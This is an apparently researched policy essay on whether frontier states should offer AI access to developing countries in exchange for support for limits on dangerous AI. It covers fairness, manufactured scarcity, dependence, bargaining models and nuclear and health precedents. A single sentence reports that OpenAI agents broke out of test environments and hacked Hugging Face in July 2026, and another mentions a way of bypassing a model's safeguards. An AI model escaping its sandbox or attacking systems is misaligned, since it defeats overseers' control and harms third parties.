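Some critics think frontier states should widen access to AI without asking for support in return. They argue that people everywhere are owed a share of the technology's benefits, that a frontier state can create the shortage it offers to relieve, and that a country dependent on foreign AI is exposed to threats, because anyone who can take away its computing centre can use that power to make demands.

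Few of these critics reject every condition. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that "sharing" may resemble dependency, but they want developing countries to bargain on their own terms. Both also helped write the Oxford-led framework by Adan and colleagues, which includes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues treat coercion as a risk that good design might reduce, and none of these writers opposes trading altogether.

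### Access as something owed

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) claims that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. The paper introduces this claim with two stories. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use the design free of charge.

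They give five arguments for this. People have human rights to things like health care and food, which technology helps provide. Sharing technology can do a lot of good. Nobody chooses where they are born. Inventors build on knowledge that all of humanity accumulated. The rules of the world economy help keep poor countries poor.

The case against conditions needs more than this:

1. Everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced AI.
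2. Nobody should have to pay for what they are already owed.
3. A condition on access is a form of payment.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend only the first premise, and they keep it separate from the question of how to control risks. They also admit gaps in the individual arguments. The human rights argument loses its force once people's basic needs are met, and AI is not yet necessary for meeting most of those needs. People can also have a claim to benefit from AI without having a claim to any particular system. A patient in Malawi may be owed a good diagnosis, which a hospital could provide through an API without owning any advanced chips.

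The third premise is true of some conditions and false of others. A pharmacist asks for a prescription to prevent misuse of the medicine, not as payment for it. Similarly, a rule against using shared computers to design a biological weapon protects other people from misuse of the computers. But a country that must vote a certain way at the United Nations, or promise to stop buying from China, is giving something in exchange for access. The fairness argument therefore counts against trading access for political support, but not against safeguards on the access itself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves would restrict uses of AI that threaten human rights, such as mass surveillance by authoritarian states.

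Civil-society groups in developing countries add that their countries already contribute to AI. In Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two networks argue that communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI without power over it or a fair share of the gains. The networks have 45 and 26 member organisations, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). If they are right, a frontier state that asks for political support in return for access is asking these countries to give more for a technology they already help to produce.

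Wiaterek and Snoeij point to a precedent in global health. Developing countries provide genetic material for research in rich countries, but despite several international agreements they usually fail to get the resulting products, such as those used in pandemics. This is a good reason to distrust promises of sharing but a weaker reason to distrust conditions, since the developing countries handed over something valuable without making sure they would get the products in return.

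### Scarcity that the supplier creates

Dennis and colleagues describe how a frontier state could create a bargaining chip. It would first put new controls on a technology that other countries could otherwise have bought, then offer to ease them in exchange for an agreement that included some benefit sharing but mainly protected the state's own lead.

Travellers may willingly pay to cross a river whether the person charging them has built a new bridge or fenced off a ford that everyone used for free. The new bridge leaves those who pay better off than before, but the person who fenced off the ford is charging travellers to remove an obstacle he put there.

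To show that a frontier state is blocking access to technology in order to gain leverage, a critic has to establish that other countries could otherwise have bought it, and that the state had no good independent reason to restrict it. The first is often easy to show for chips, at least where buyers have the money. The second is harder because export controls usually have a security rationale, which governments can sincerely believe in while also enjoying the leverage.

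Two questions help in judging a condition on access: whether the restriction would still exist if the state could get nothing for lifting it, and whether the condition addresses the reason for the restriction. If Washington withholds chips because it fears secret training runs, inspections address that fear, while a vote in Washington's favor would leave the risk unchanged.

In *The Politics of Inevitability* (The Global, 2026), Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute gives a current example of access that depends on politics. Pax Silica, an American-led coalition formed in December 2025, links chips, computing power and critical minerals, and membership depends on geopolitical alignment. In July 2026 China launched a rival organisation for AI cooperation, aimed at the Global South. Schoemaker thinks that a state with little capacity is left to "accept this patron or that one",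 while Europe can at least bargain with assets such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines.

A country worried about artificial scarcity is better off with two rival patrons than one, because neither can easily withhold what the other is giving away. This is already true of models. Sunflower, a Ugandan language model, is built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3. For newer work, its developer used Google's Gemma, which needs less computing power and can run on phones, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026). Neither Washington nor Beijing could have demanded much from Uganda in exchange for access to models of this kind.

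SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* notes that Washington cannot switch off a Chinese model that Malaysia has already downloaded, but that the model still runs on someone else's chips. Chinese firms have also begun to hold back their best systems. So the manufactured-scarcity argument is strongest for advanced chips and the most capable closed models, and weak for the ordinary models that most businesses in poor countries use.

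### Dependence and the threat of withdrawal

A bargain that is generous at first can become coercive later. Dennis and colleagues imagine a country that comes to rely on foreign models for economic growth and public services. Its supplier then threatens to cut off access unless the government adopts some unrelated policy. Refusing may leave the country worse off than if it had never accepted the bargain, because it has reorganised its hospitals and tax offices around the foreign system and neglected the alternatives.

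Access to AI can be withdrawn quickly. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

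The order arrived on the afternoon of 12 June and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026), so the company disabled both models for everyone that day. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

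The episode is strong evidence that a frontier state can withdraw access within hours, even from partners it has just admitted. It is not evidence of blackmail, because Washington does not seem to have asked the affected countries for anything. American customers also lost access to the models, and everyone kept access to Anthropic's less powerful ones.

Most of the users who lost access were ordinary customers who had not accepted any limit on dangerous AI in return for it. Users risk becoming dependent on any foreign service that its owner can switch off, whether they bought it, received it as aid or got it through a bargain. A treaty that listed the only permitted reasons for suspension might even make a country safer than an ordinary customer, if the supplier kept to it. The risk of dependence is an argument against a bargain in particular only if the country could otherwise have had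 AI that it controlled, such as an open-weight model running on its own machines.

The damage from withdrawing access depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. A ministry that loses its American model can switch to another in a few difficult weeks if the gap is small. If the gap is large and growing, the ministry has no comparable replacement, which makes the supplier's threat to withdraw access stronger.

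### What the critics want instead

The two civil-society networks want rich countries to pay for AI infrastructure that people in the Global South would run. They base this on "common but differentiated responsibilities" in their full statement, published by the African internet-policy group CIPESA (2026). The phrase, from environmental law, means that all states share a problem, but those that did more to cause it or have more means to solve it should do more. The networks also want a global public computing facility, with a central hub coordinating research centres in many places.

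Under this principle, the money is a responsibility of the rich states, so they cannot present it as a favour. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether rich countries deliver the promised finance and technology, which reverses the usual condition. An AI treaty could copy this, but a frontier state that feared a catastrophe would not want the limit to lapse whenever a donor missed a payment.

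The next demand is for domestic capability. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026) summarises a meeting of civil-society groups and researchers in New Delhi in February 2026. It calls for firms, public institutions and researchers to have non-discriminatory access to computing power, data and skilled people. It also sets a red line against adopting AI in ways that deepen dependence on a few firms or on foreign infrastructure without building skills at home. For example, a ministry that buys a foreign tutoring system for its schools might insist that local engineers learn to adapt and run it.

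The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) warns that heavily indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policy, and recommends that they focus on helping businesses use AI. Electricity is another obstacle. In May 2026 Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre that would have taken a third of the country's generating capacity, according to SAIIA.

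Countries can spread the cost of AI by pooling resources regionally. SAIIA recommends that they share computers, support small open-source models and bargain for chips together, with help from the development bank of the BRICS countries. Data & Society's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty in and from the Majority World* accepts that such pools cannot match the technology industry's scale or speed, but values the collective control they offer. Like a joint laboratory, a pool would still depend on foreign chips.

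The critics also want a say in the rules. Dennis and colleagues call this "sharing governance" and suggest treating it as a further kind of benefit. It could change how governments enforce a limit as well as who writes it. A study of regional AI governance by the Bennett School at Cambridge (2025) found that peer support and skills transfer secure compliance better than punitive sanctions where governments lack the capacity to carry out the rules. Such help is useful to an understaffed regulator that wants to comply, but it would do little about a government that meant to cheat.

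These groups still support limits on AI. In their joint statement, the networks ask every country to stop selling and using the kinds of AI that most threaten human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons. In Derechos Digitales' *Global South Alliance written submission to the UN Global Dialogue* (2026), the alliance also recommends red lines for developing AI. The groups don't ask for payment in return in either document. But these are mostly limits on harmful uses that already exist. Shobhit S. and Sanjay complain that the emphasis on "AI safety" confines governance to "technical and often speculative risks" and neglects present inequalities. Free access might therefore earn these groups' goodwill without winning their support for a cap on training runs.

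### When an offer becomes a threat

An offer gives a government a new option and leaves it no worse off if it refuses, while a threat leaves it worse off than before if it refuses. Whether a government faces an offer or a threat depends on the starting point.

Suppose Ghana can buy advanced chips freely and gains 100 units a year from them. In one case, a frontier state bans the sales, then offers to lift the ban if Ghana votes at the United Nations for a limit on catastrophically dangerous AI. Ghana would lose 10 units because the vote would annoy another trading partner. In the other case, the sales continue, and the frontier state offers new funding worth 50 units if Ghana admits inspectors to its large data centres. Ghana would lose 20 units from the inspections.

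| Ghana's position | Lifting a new export ban in return for a vote | New funding in return for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Before the frontier state acts | 100 | 100 |
| If Ghana refuses | 0 | 100 |
| If Ghana accepts | 90 | 130 |

It would make sense for Ghana to accept in both cases, so its signature alone does not show whether it was under pressure. In the first case, Ghana ends up worse off than it began, whatever it does, and the frontier state gets a vote that restrains nobody. In the second, Ghana gains, and the inspections make the limit easier to enforce.

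People could disagree about the starting point, though. If the ban had existed for ten years for a sound security reason, lifting it would look much more like an offer. If Ghana were owed the 50 anyway, as the fairness argument might imply, withholding it until inspectors arrived would look more like a threat. And if Ghana had built its universities around the funding for a decade, warning that it would end unless Ghana accepted a new demand would be a threat.

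Pressure on Ghana to accept the limit can be coercive even though the limit protects Ghana too. An employer who threatens to cut a worker's pay unless she gives up smoking is coercing her, even if quitting lengthens her life. But a shared danger can justify some pressure. A country that hosts an AI system able to escape human control endangers people everywhere, and those people have a strong claim to stop it whether or not its government agrees.

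That justification applies only to restrictions on dangerous AI, and real conditions usually restrict more. Dennis and colleagues point out that monitoring built into shared computers can stop recipients from using them independently and for their own goals. A low cap on training would also forbid some harmless models. And a frontier state that exempted its own laboratories could hardly defend the condition as protection for everyone.

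Refusing to trade also has a downside for developing states. A government that receives free computing time keeps its bargaining power, because it still has its vote and its customs officers and can ask for something in return for their help. It loses that power if it gives its support away, or if it turns down a trade and then waits for free access that never comes. There is a serious risk that free access would never come, because few rich countries meet the existing target for foreign aid.

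Countries also have very unequal bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that India is OpenAI's second-largest market and suggest it could use this to demand frontier models and the means to build its own. Malawi has no comparable leverage. If frontier states shared AI only with countries whose cooperation they needed, the poorest would get the least, even though they have the strongest claim under the fairness argument. Frontier states could avoid this by giving basic access according to need, with no political conditions, and paying extra for costly work such as inspections.

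## Would access win developing states' support?

A government deciding whether to join a benefit-sharing bargain has to compare what it would have inside with what it would have outside. Joining pays if

*pV* + *R* > *C* + *O*

where *V* is the value of the promised access, *p* is the chance that the access arrives, *R* is the reduction in risk that depends on this state's joining, *C* is the cost of obeying the limit, and *O* is the outside option.

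*R* is usually small, because a country that stays out still gets most of the protection, and its government should count only what joining adds. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country $20 billion, and joining would cut the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points because a reckless developer could no longer build there. *R* is then $20 million a year. If no developer would have built there anyway, *R* is zero.

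The table applies the condition to two imaginary states, one with the electricity and land for large data centres, like Brazil, and one without, like Malawi. The numbers are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| | State that could host large data centres | State that could not |
|---|---|---|
| Promised access (*V*) | 500 | 60 |
| Chance of delivery (*p*) | 80% | 50% |
| Expected access (*pV*) | 400 | 30 |
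| Risk reduction from joining (*R*) | 20 | 0 |
| Cost of the limit (*C*) | 200 | 2 |
| Outside option (*O*) | 300 | 20 |
| Net gain from joining | −80 | +8 |

The poorer state joins and the potential host refuses, even though the host is offered much more and is more likely to receive it. Obeying the limit costs the poorer state little more than a few officials' salaries, but it costs the host investment from developers who wanted a country without such rules. The host also has better offers from elsewhere. Joining would make sense for the host only if it were at least 96 percent sure of delivery, compared with 37 percent for the poorer state. With numbers like these, access most easily wins over the states whose participation does least to enforce the limit.

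The frontier states could win over the host by offering more. They could also raise the limit's threshold. If this cut the host's cost from 200 to 100, the host would join, but the rule would be weaker. Or they could block the host's other suppliers, which would create the manufactured scarcity that critics of conditional access object to.

A less expensive change is to let members keep their other suppliers. The condition above assumes that a member gives up its outside option, for example by agreeing to stop buying from China. If it can keep that option and use whichever system is better, it still has *O* when the promised access fails to arrive. It then gains from joining if *p*(*V* − *O*) + *R* > *C*. The poorer state's gain rises from 8 to 18, and the host's loss shrinks from 80 to 20. A frontier state that also requires members to give up other suppliers therefore has to offer more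 in exchange for safety commitments.

### What developing states asked for in 2026

Governments discussed access to AI at three large meetings in 2026 and made much the same requests at each. The India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February ended with a declaration that more than 80 countries endorsed, including the United States and China. The declaration focused mainly on spreading the technology through wider access to computing and models, training, and shared examples of useful applications. Its commitments were voluntary, and it did not limit what anyone may build.

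The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The most detailed list of demands came from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It asks for:

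- money for AI infrastructure, including through the proposed Global Fund;
- mandatory transfer of AI technology, together with training;
- support for open-source AI, so that countries can adapt it and avoid depending on one supplier;
- control over how others use their national data, and a fair share of the benefits;
- a substantive part in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods.

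Some of these requests would not conflict with a limit on catastrophically dangerous AI. A new power line for a hospital or a course for Zambian engineers does not help anyone build a forbidden system. Open-source AI and compulsory technology transfer are harder to reconcile with a strict limit, because the limit would have to forbid them above some level of capability. The South Centre also wants national rules that work together without being uniform. That would suit most AI regulation, but a cap on dangerous training runs has to be much the same everywhere, or developers will move to the country with the highest cap.

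UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs of the Geneva meeting saw agreement in four areas: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights, and the need for international cooperation. The co-chairs added that countries need the capacity to use AI, not just access to it. A limit on catastrophically dangerous AI was not among the four areas, although IISD, a sustainable-development institute, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had included safety and red lines in his priorities for the meeting.

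Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that in the UN's consultations for the dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. This is evidence of what governments want most, but it doesn't show that they would oppose a limit. A minister can think computers for schools are more urgent than a cap on training runs and still sign the cap. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that at a separate meeting in Geneva, participants from several sectors asked for red lines and also complained that financing was the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide.

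At the World AI Conference in Shanghai later in July, China presented itself as the supplier of what developing countries were asking for. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes a Chinese package of training and infrastructure, combined with a bid for more influence over global rules. Some speakers from developing economies worried that regulation would come too early. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and wanted countries to be able to take part in the AI economy first.

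These requests suggest that many proposals offer the wrong thing. Subsidised use of a frontier model is worth little to a ministry without reliable electricity or staff who can adapt the model. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right conditions. Malawi's economy is roughly $11 billion, so a 4 percent gain would be about $440 million a year by the end of that decade. Much of that gain would depend on power lines and schools, so an offer that included them would have a much higher *V* than model access alone.

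### Whether any government has named a price

The UN General Assembly in September 2026 was a better test of governments' views on limits, because AI's dangers were in the news by then. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. De Mooij's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

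Pakistan came closest to linking its support to access. It backed calls to slow the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Pakistan was setting a condition on what the limit may be used for, but it did not say, at least in the quoted remarks, that it would withdraw its support unless it received chips or money.

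Other governments asked for rules without mentioning anything in return. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said it would be an "unforgivable historical omission" to leave technology companies and AI unregulated, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI just before the debate opened. But calls for regulation are much easier to support than a specific cap, and Lula's remark could cover anything from market power to child safety.

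The Democratic Republic of Congo wanted a part in writing the rules. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to create. Frontier states can meet this demand without sharing any technology, though a country with a real vote may use it to loosen the limits on dangerous AI.

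In these speeches and the Shanghai remarks, no serving government offered to support a catastrophic limit in exchange for access, or opposed one because it lacked access. Enkhbayar had left office long before, and he was talking about AI governance in general. The evidence is limited, because journalists quoted only a small share of the 128 governments and diplomats often bargain in private. Governments also had no reason to state their terms yet. Nobody had shown them a draft limit that would require them to give anything up, and negotiators who state their terms early usually concede something.

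The clearest opposition came from the United States, the country with the most access to AI. In his speech to the General Assembly, President Donald Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", Global Times reports. More aid to Malawi or Pakistan would not address US opposition.

### What rival suppliers already offer

In late 2026 a developing state could get substantial access to AI without promising to support limits on dangerous AI. Models were the easiest part to get elsewhere, since China's open-weight systems are free to download. Participants at a Brookings dialogue in July thought Chinese help with AI had come more through such releases than through diplomatic commitments. They also said firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were too expensive or hard to get.

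Third World Network cites an analysis by the think tank RAND, which found that American models received about 93 percent of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6 percent. The count is more than a year old, and it may understate how much China's offer matters because it leaves out anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, which is how a university or software company would probably use an open-weight system.

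China's new World AI Cooperation Organization is so far a weaker alternative than the models. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The Brookings participants noted that few of the signatories were African and none were Western, and one description of it was an "optics exercise" without clear commitments. It could still become important if China gives it a budget. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June, while China's top diplomat was promoting the idea, the G7 was discussing which "trusted partners" should have access to American models. Countries that did not expect to be included had an obvious reason to listen to China.

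The United States has also been trying to sell AI abroad. Under an order Trump signed in July 2025, the government promotes packages of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers. At a summit in June 2026, 34 other countries joined the United States in a pro-growth statement on "AI Opportunity Partnership", and ten new partners joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition. But after Washington suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable model, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they could keep using frontier models.

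Smaller suppliers are also emerging. South Korea has proposed a Global AI Hub that would bring in development banks and UN agencies. The UN Development Programme and GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, have agreed to work together on access to computing power in Africa (Whitehead 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). Neither effort has resources close to those of the two frontier states, but what they offer might be enough for a government with modest needs.

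Falling prices make it more attractive for a government to refuse the deal, even if no rival makes an offer. If prices fell to about a third of their level each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate computing needs do, a service that costs $60 million today would cost $20 million in a year and about $2 million in three years. Accepting a permanent limit in return for ten years of today's models would then be a poor deal for a government.

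The poorer state in the table might still choose to join for some time. It loses only 2 from the limit, so if it can keep its other suppliers, it gains from joining until it can get about 56 of the promised 60 elsewhere. The potential host is more sensitive to competition because it loses much more from the limit. A rival that offers the host chips without inspections can easily break the bargain.

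Competition among suppliers is weakest for advanced chips and for the electricity, skills and long-term finance that developing states requested in Geneva. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a choice between closed American systems and open Chinese ones, with chips and computing infrastructure concentrated in the same two countries. If both countries attached the same condition to their chips and cloud services, developing states would lose most of their alternatives. If only one did, the other could take its customers. The bargain with developing states therefore probably depends on the United States and China agreeing first.

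### What the support is worth when two countries decide most of the matter

The United States and China control most of the world's AI computing power, so if neither accepts a limit, signatures from 150 other governments will do very little to stop a dangerous system. Chatham House points out that the UN process cannot bind either country, so the other governments could not impose a limit by outvoting them. At the Security Council in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

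The United States and China have begun to discuss limits directly, and in September they reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Developing states had no part in those talks, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that either leader thought their consent was necessary.

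Britain is trying to involve more countries through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact. It would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for countries to report incidents, and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is seeking this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

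These three elements would require little of most developing states, because the independent checks would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. Britain may therefore not need to offer them anything in return for signing. That would change if the compact later included inspections of data centres or a cap on training. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are all in the G20, and the first three in particular could attract large data centres. They would then have concessions to offer in exchange for access.

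Developing states' support becomes more valuable once the two powers have restrained themselves. Other developers would then start to catch up, and companies that wanted to continue would look for a country with cheap electricity and no rules. If Brazil or Malaysia refused to host them, the pause could last years longer. A refusal by Malawi would add almost nothing until training became much cheaper.

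A treaty that restricted chips would also need ports to help verify and track shipments. Under Pax Silica, the State Department is planning a system to do this for chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs authorities. The project is meant to secure supply chains and speed up trade and has no connection to a limit on dangerous AI, but its budget gives a rough idea of what that help would cost. Brookings reports that the department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million, which is very small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

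UN votes are less valuable, but they still help. A limit that most governments endorse is harder to portray as a way to keep poor countries behind, and inspectors may find it easier to enter a country whose government voted for inspections. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks it is too late to ask for a safety pause but that new institutions to set safeguards would help. Such institutions take years to build, and if work on them starts only once thirty countries can train dangerous systems, each of those countries will want more in return for its support.

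### Earlier attempts to pay for participation

#### The NPT

Peaceful nuclear technology was a minor reason for most countries to join the NPT. Many had no realistic prospect of building a bomb and could gain some safety if their neighbours also promised not to build one. Others depended on an American or Soviet alliance and did not want to endanger it. The promise of technology helped governments defend the treaty at home, but the assistance on offer was not large. In the early 2020s the IAEA's technical cooperation fund was about €90 million a year, shared among roughly 150 countries and territories, an average of about €0.6 million each.

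Ukraine received much more because it had much more to give up. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and joined the NPT. In return it was to receive reactor fuel (beginning with 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium), at least $175 million in American help with disarmament, and assurances about its borders from the United States, Britain and Russia. The deal achieved disarmament, and the last warheads left in 1996. But Ukraine had asked for security above all, and Russia later broke its assurance.

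#### Nuclear fuel in place of enrichment

Since the 1970s, suppliers have repeatedly offered reactor fuel or a share in an international plant to countries that would give up making fuel themselves. The results were mixed. According to Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, the main reasons were that the United States often put other interests first and that the recipient's decision usually depended more on its wider relationship with Washington than on the fuel offer.

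In 1974, for example, Iran under the Shah was planning 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power, and American companies hoped to supply six to eight reactors in a programme worth an estimated $6.8 billion. Washington wanted to keep Iran from separating plutonium on its own, so it proposed a plant owned jointly by several countries. Iranian negotiators rejected this in October 1975. According to the American ambassador, Richard Helms, they resented the plan as "a device to impose international control" and thought a joint plant with their neighbours was unrealistic.

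The Americans then offered to buy back the used fuel, and to let Iran process it only if the United States chose not to buy it. Iran refused that too. It could turn to France and West Germany instead, and American officials worried that strict terms would make it do so. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, supported joint plants in public but called the idea a "fraud" in private. He thought a host country could expel its foreign partners, whose governments might then stay silent to protect their other interests.

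Iran's refusal fits the joining condition well, because Iran had a good alternative and the Shah's government objected to unequal treatment in itself. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping reflects the same objection. A joint AI laboratory that looks like a way to supervise its poorer members could therefore put off the governments it was meant to attract.

Cleary argues that more general offers of fuel attracted little interest because most countries could already buy fuel easily on the open market. The IAEA later opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, for which donors had pledged about $150 million, and received the first uranium in 2019. To make the bank acceptable to developing states, the agency did not require users to give up enrichment. No country is known to have drawn on it. The bank may be worth having as insurance against a cut-off, but it did not lead any country to limit enrichment.

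The United States had more success with countries that valued their wider relationship with it. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and Taiwan later accepted the same terms. South Korea gave up a French reprocessing plant in 1976 under American pressure. Taiwan and South Korea relied on the United States for their defence, which gave it much more leverage than fuel alone would have. Pakistan kept its plans for a reprocessing plant that year despite an American offer of attack aircraft, because it was more worried about India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974. Few developing states today depend on a frontier state's AI as heavily as South Korea depended on American troops.

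#### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

A developing country has openly withheld cooperation on global health over access to vaccines. Vaccine makers need samples of new flu viruses, which countries used to send to the World Health Organization (WHO) free of charge. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford.

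The dispute led to an agreement in 2011. Companies that use the WHO's flu network together pay about $28 million a year towards preparedness, and vaccine makers that receive samples promise the WHO a share of their production in a pandemic. Countries kept sharing samples, but there has not yet been a flu pandemic to show whether vaccine makers will keep their promise.

WHO members tried to extend the exchange to other dangerous pathogens in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 after three years of negotiation. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. The members left the details to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies,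 had already announced that it was leaving the WHO.

Indonesia could bargain with its virus samples because no one else had them. Most developing states have nothing comparable in AI, except perhaps where they control land, electricity, minerals or a port. In the pandemic talks, governments agreed on the general text first and then found the terms of the exchange much harder to settle. An AI treaty that promised "fair access" but left the quantities for later could easily get stuck at the same point.

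#### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The best precedent for an AI bargain is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer by limiting chemicals such as CFCs, then common in refrigerators. China and India used relatively little of these chemicals but expected to need far more as their people bought refrigerators. Both stayed out at first, and India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, demanded help with replacement technology.

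In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion, every UN member has joined the treaty, and the world has phased out nearly 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. The rules also became much stricter during those years. The bargain raised support and strictness together more clearly than any of the other three precedents did.

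Money was only part of the reason developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing that trade. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. Substitutes were becoming available, and rich countries had accepted cuts themselves before asking others to follow. The United States has not yet accepted a limit on its own AI, and a government that gives up a powerful general-purpose model may find no substitute.

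The fund's method of payment would still be useful. It covered the extra cost of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory compared with leaving it as it was. A fund for AI could similarly pay for regulators, inspections and customs checks, and add money for the electricity and training that developing states want. For the poorer state in the table, complying costs $2 million a year, which auditors could verify from salaries and invoices. The potential host would ask for $200 million, mostly for data centres that foreign companies might have built, and it would be very hard to tell how many of them would actually have been built.

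## Whether sharing nuclear technology spread weapons

The technology that nuclear suppliers shared can also be used to make bombs, unlike the refrigerator factories that the Multilateral Fund paid for. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. "We basically gave it to them," the arms control analyst Joseph Cirincione later said of the Indian bomb.

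Peaceful nuclear help can lead to a weapon, but how often it does is harder to establish. Many countries received help and never tried to build a weapon, and a few built one mostly on their own. Political scientists have compared countries over several decades to see whether those that received more help were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. They disagree, largely because they count different things as help.

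### Studies that found a link

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, made the broadest case against sharing. The study covers more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, under which one country gave another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. The link held even for help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that no such assistance is "proliferation-proof".

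In the 2008 dissertation *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann explains how sharing nuclear technology could spread weapons. Cooperation leaves a country with trained scientists and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a weapons programme easier to carry out and more tempting to start. Much of the equipment also has both civilian and military uses. For example, hospitals break up kidney stones with a machine called a lithotripter, whose high-precision electronic switch can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq bought several of these machines and asked for 120 extra switches as "spare parts". Germany approved the export of the machines, but the extra switches never arrived.

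Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower category called "sensitive" assistance. This means helping a country design or build a weapon, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it build a plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium from used fuel. Twelve countries received such assistance between 1945 and 2000.

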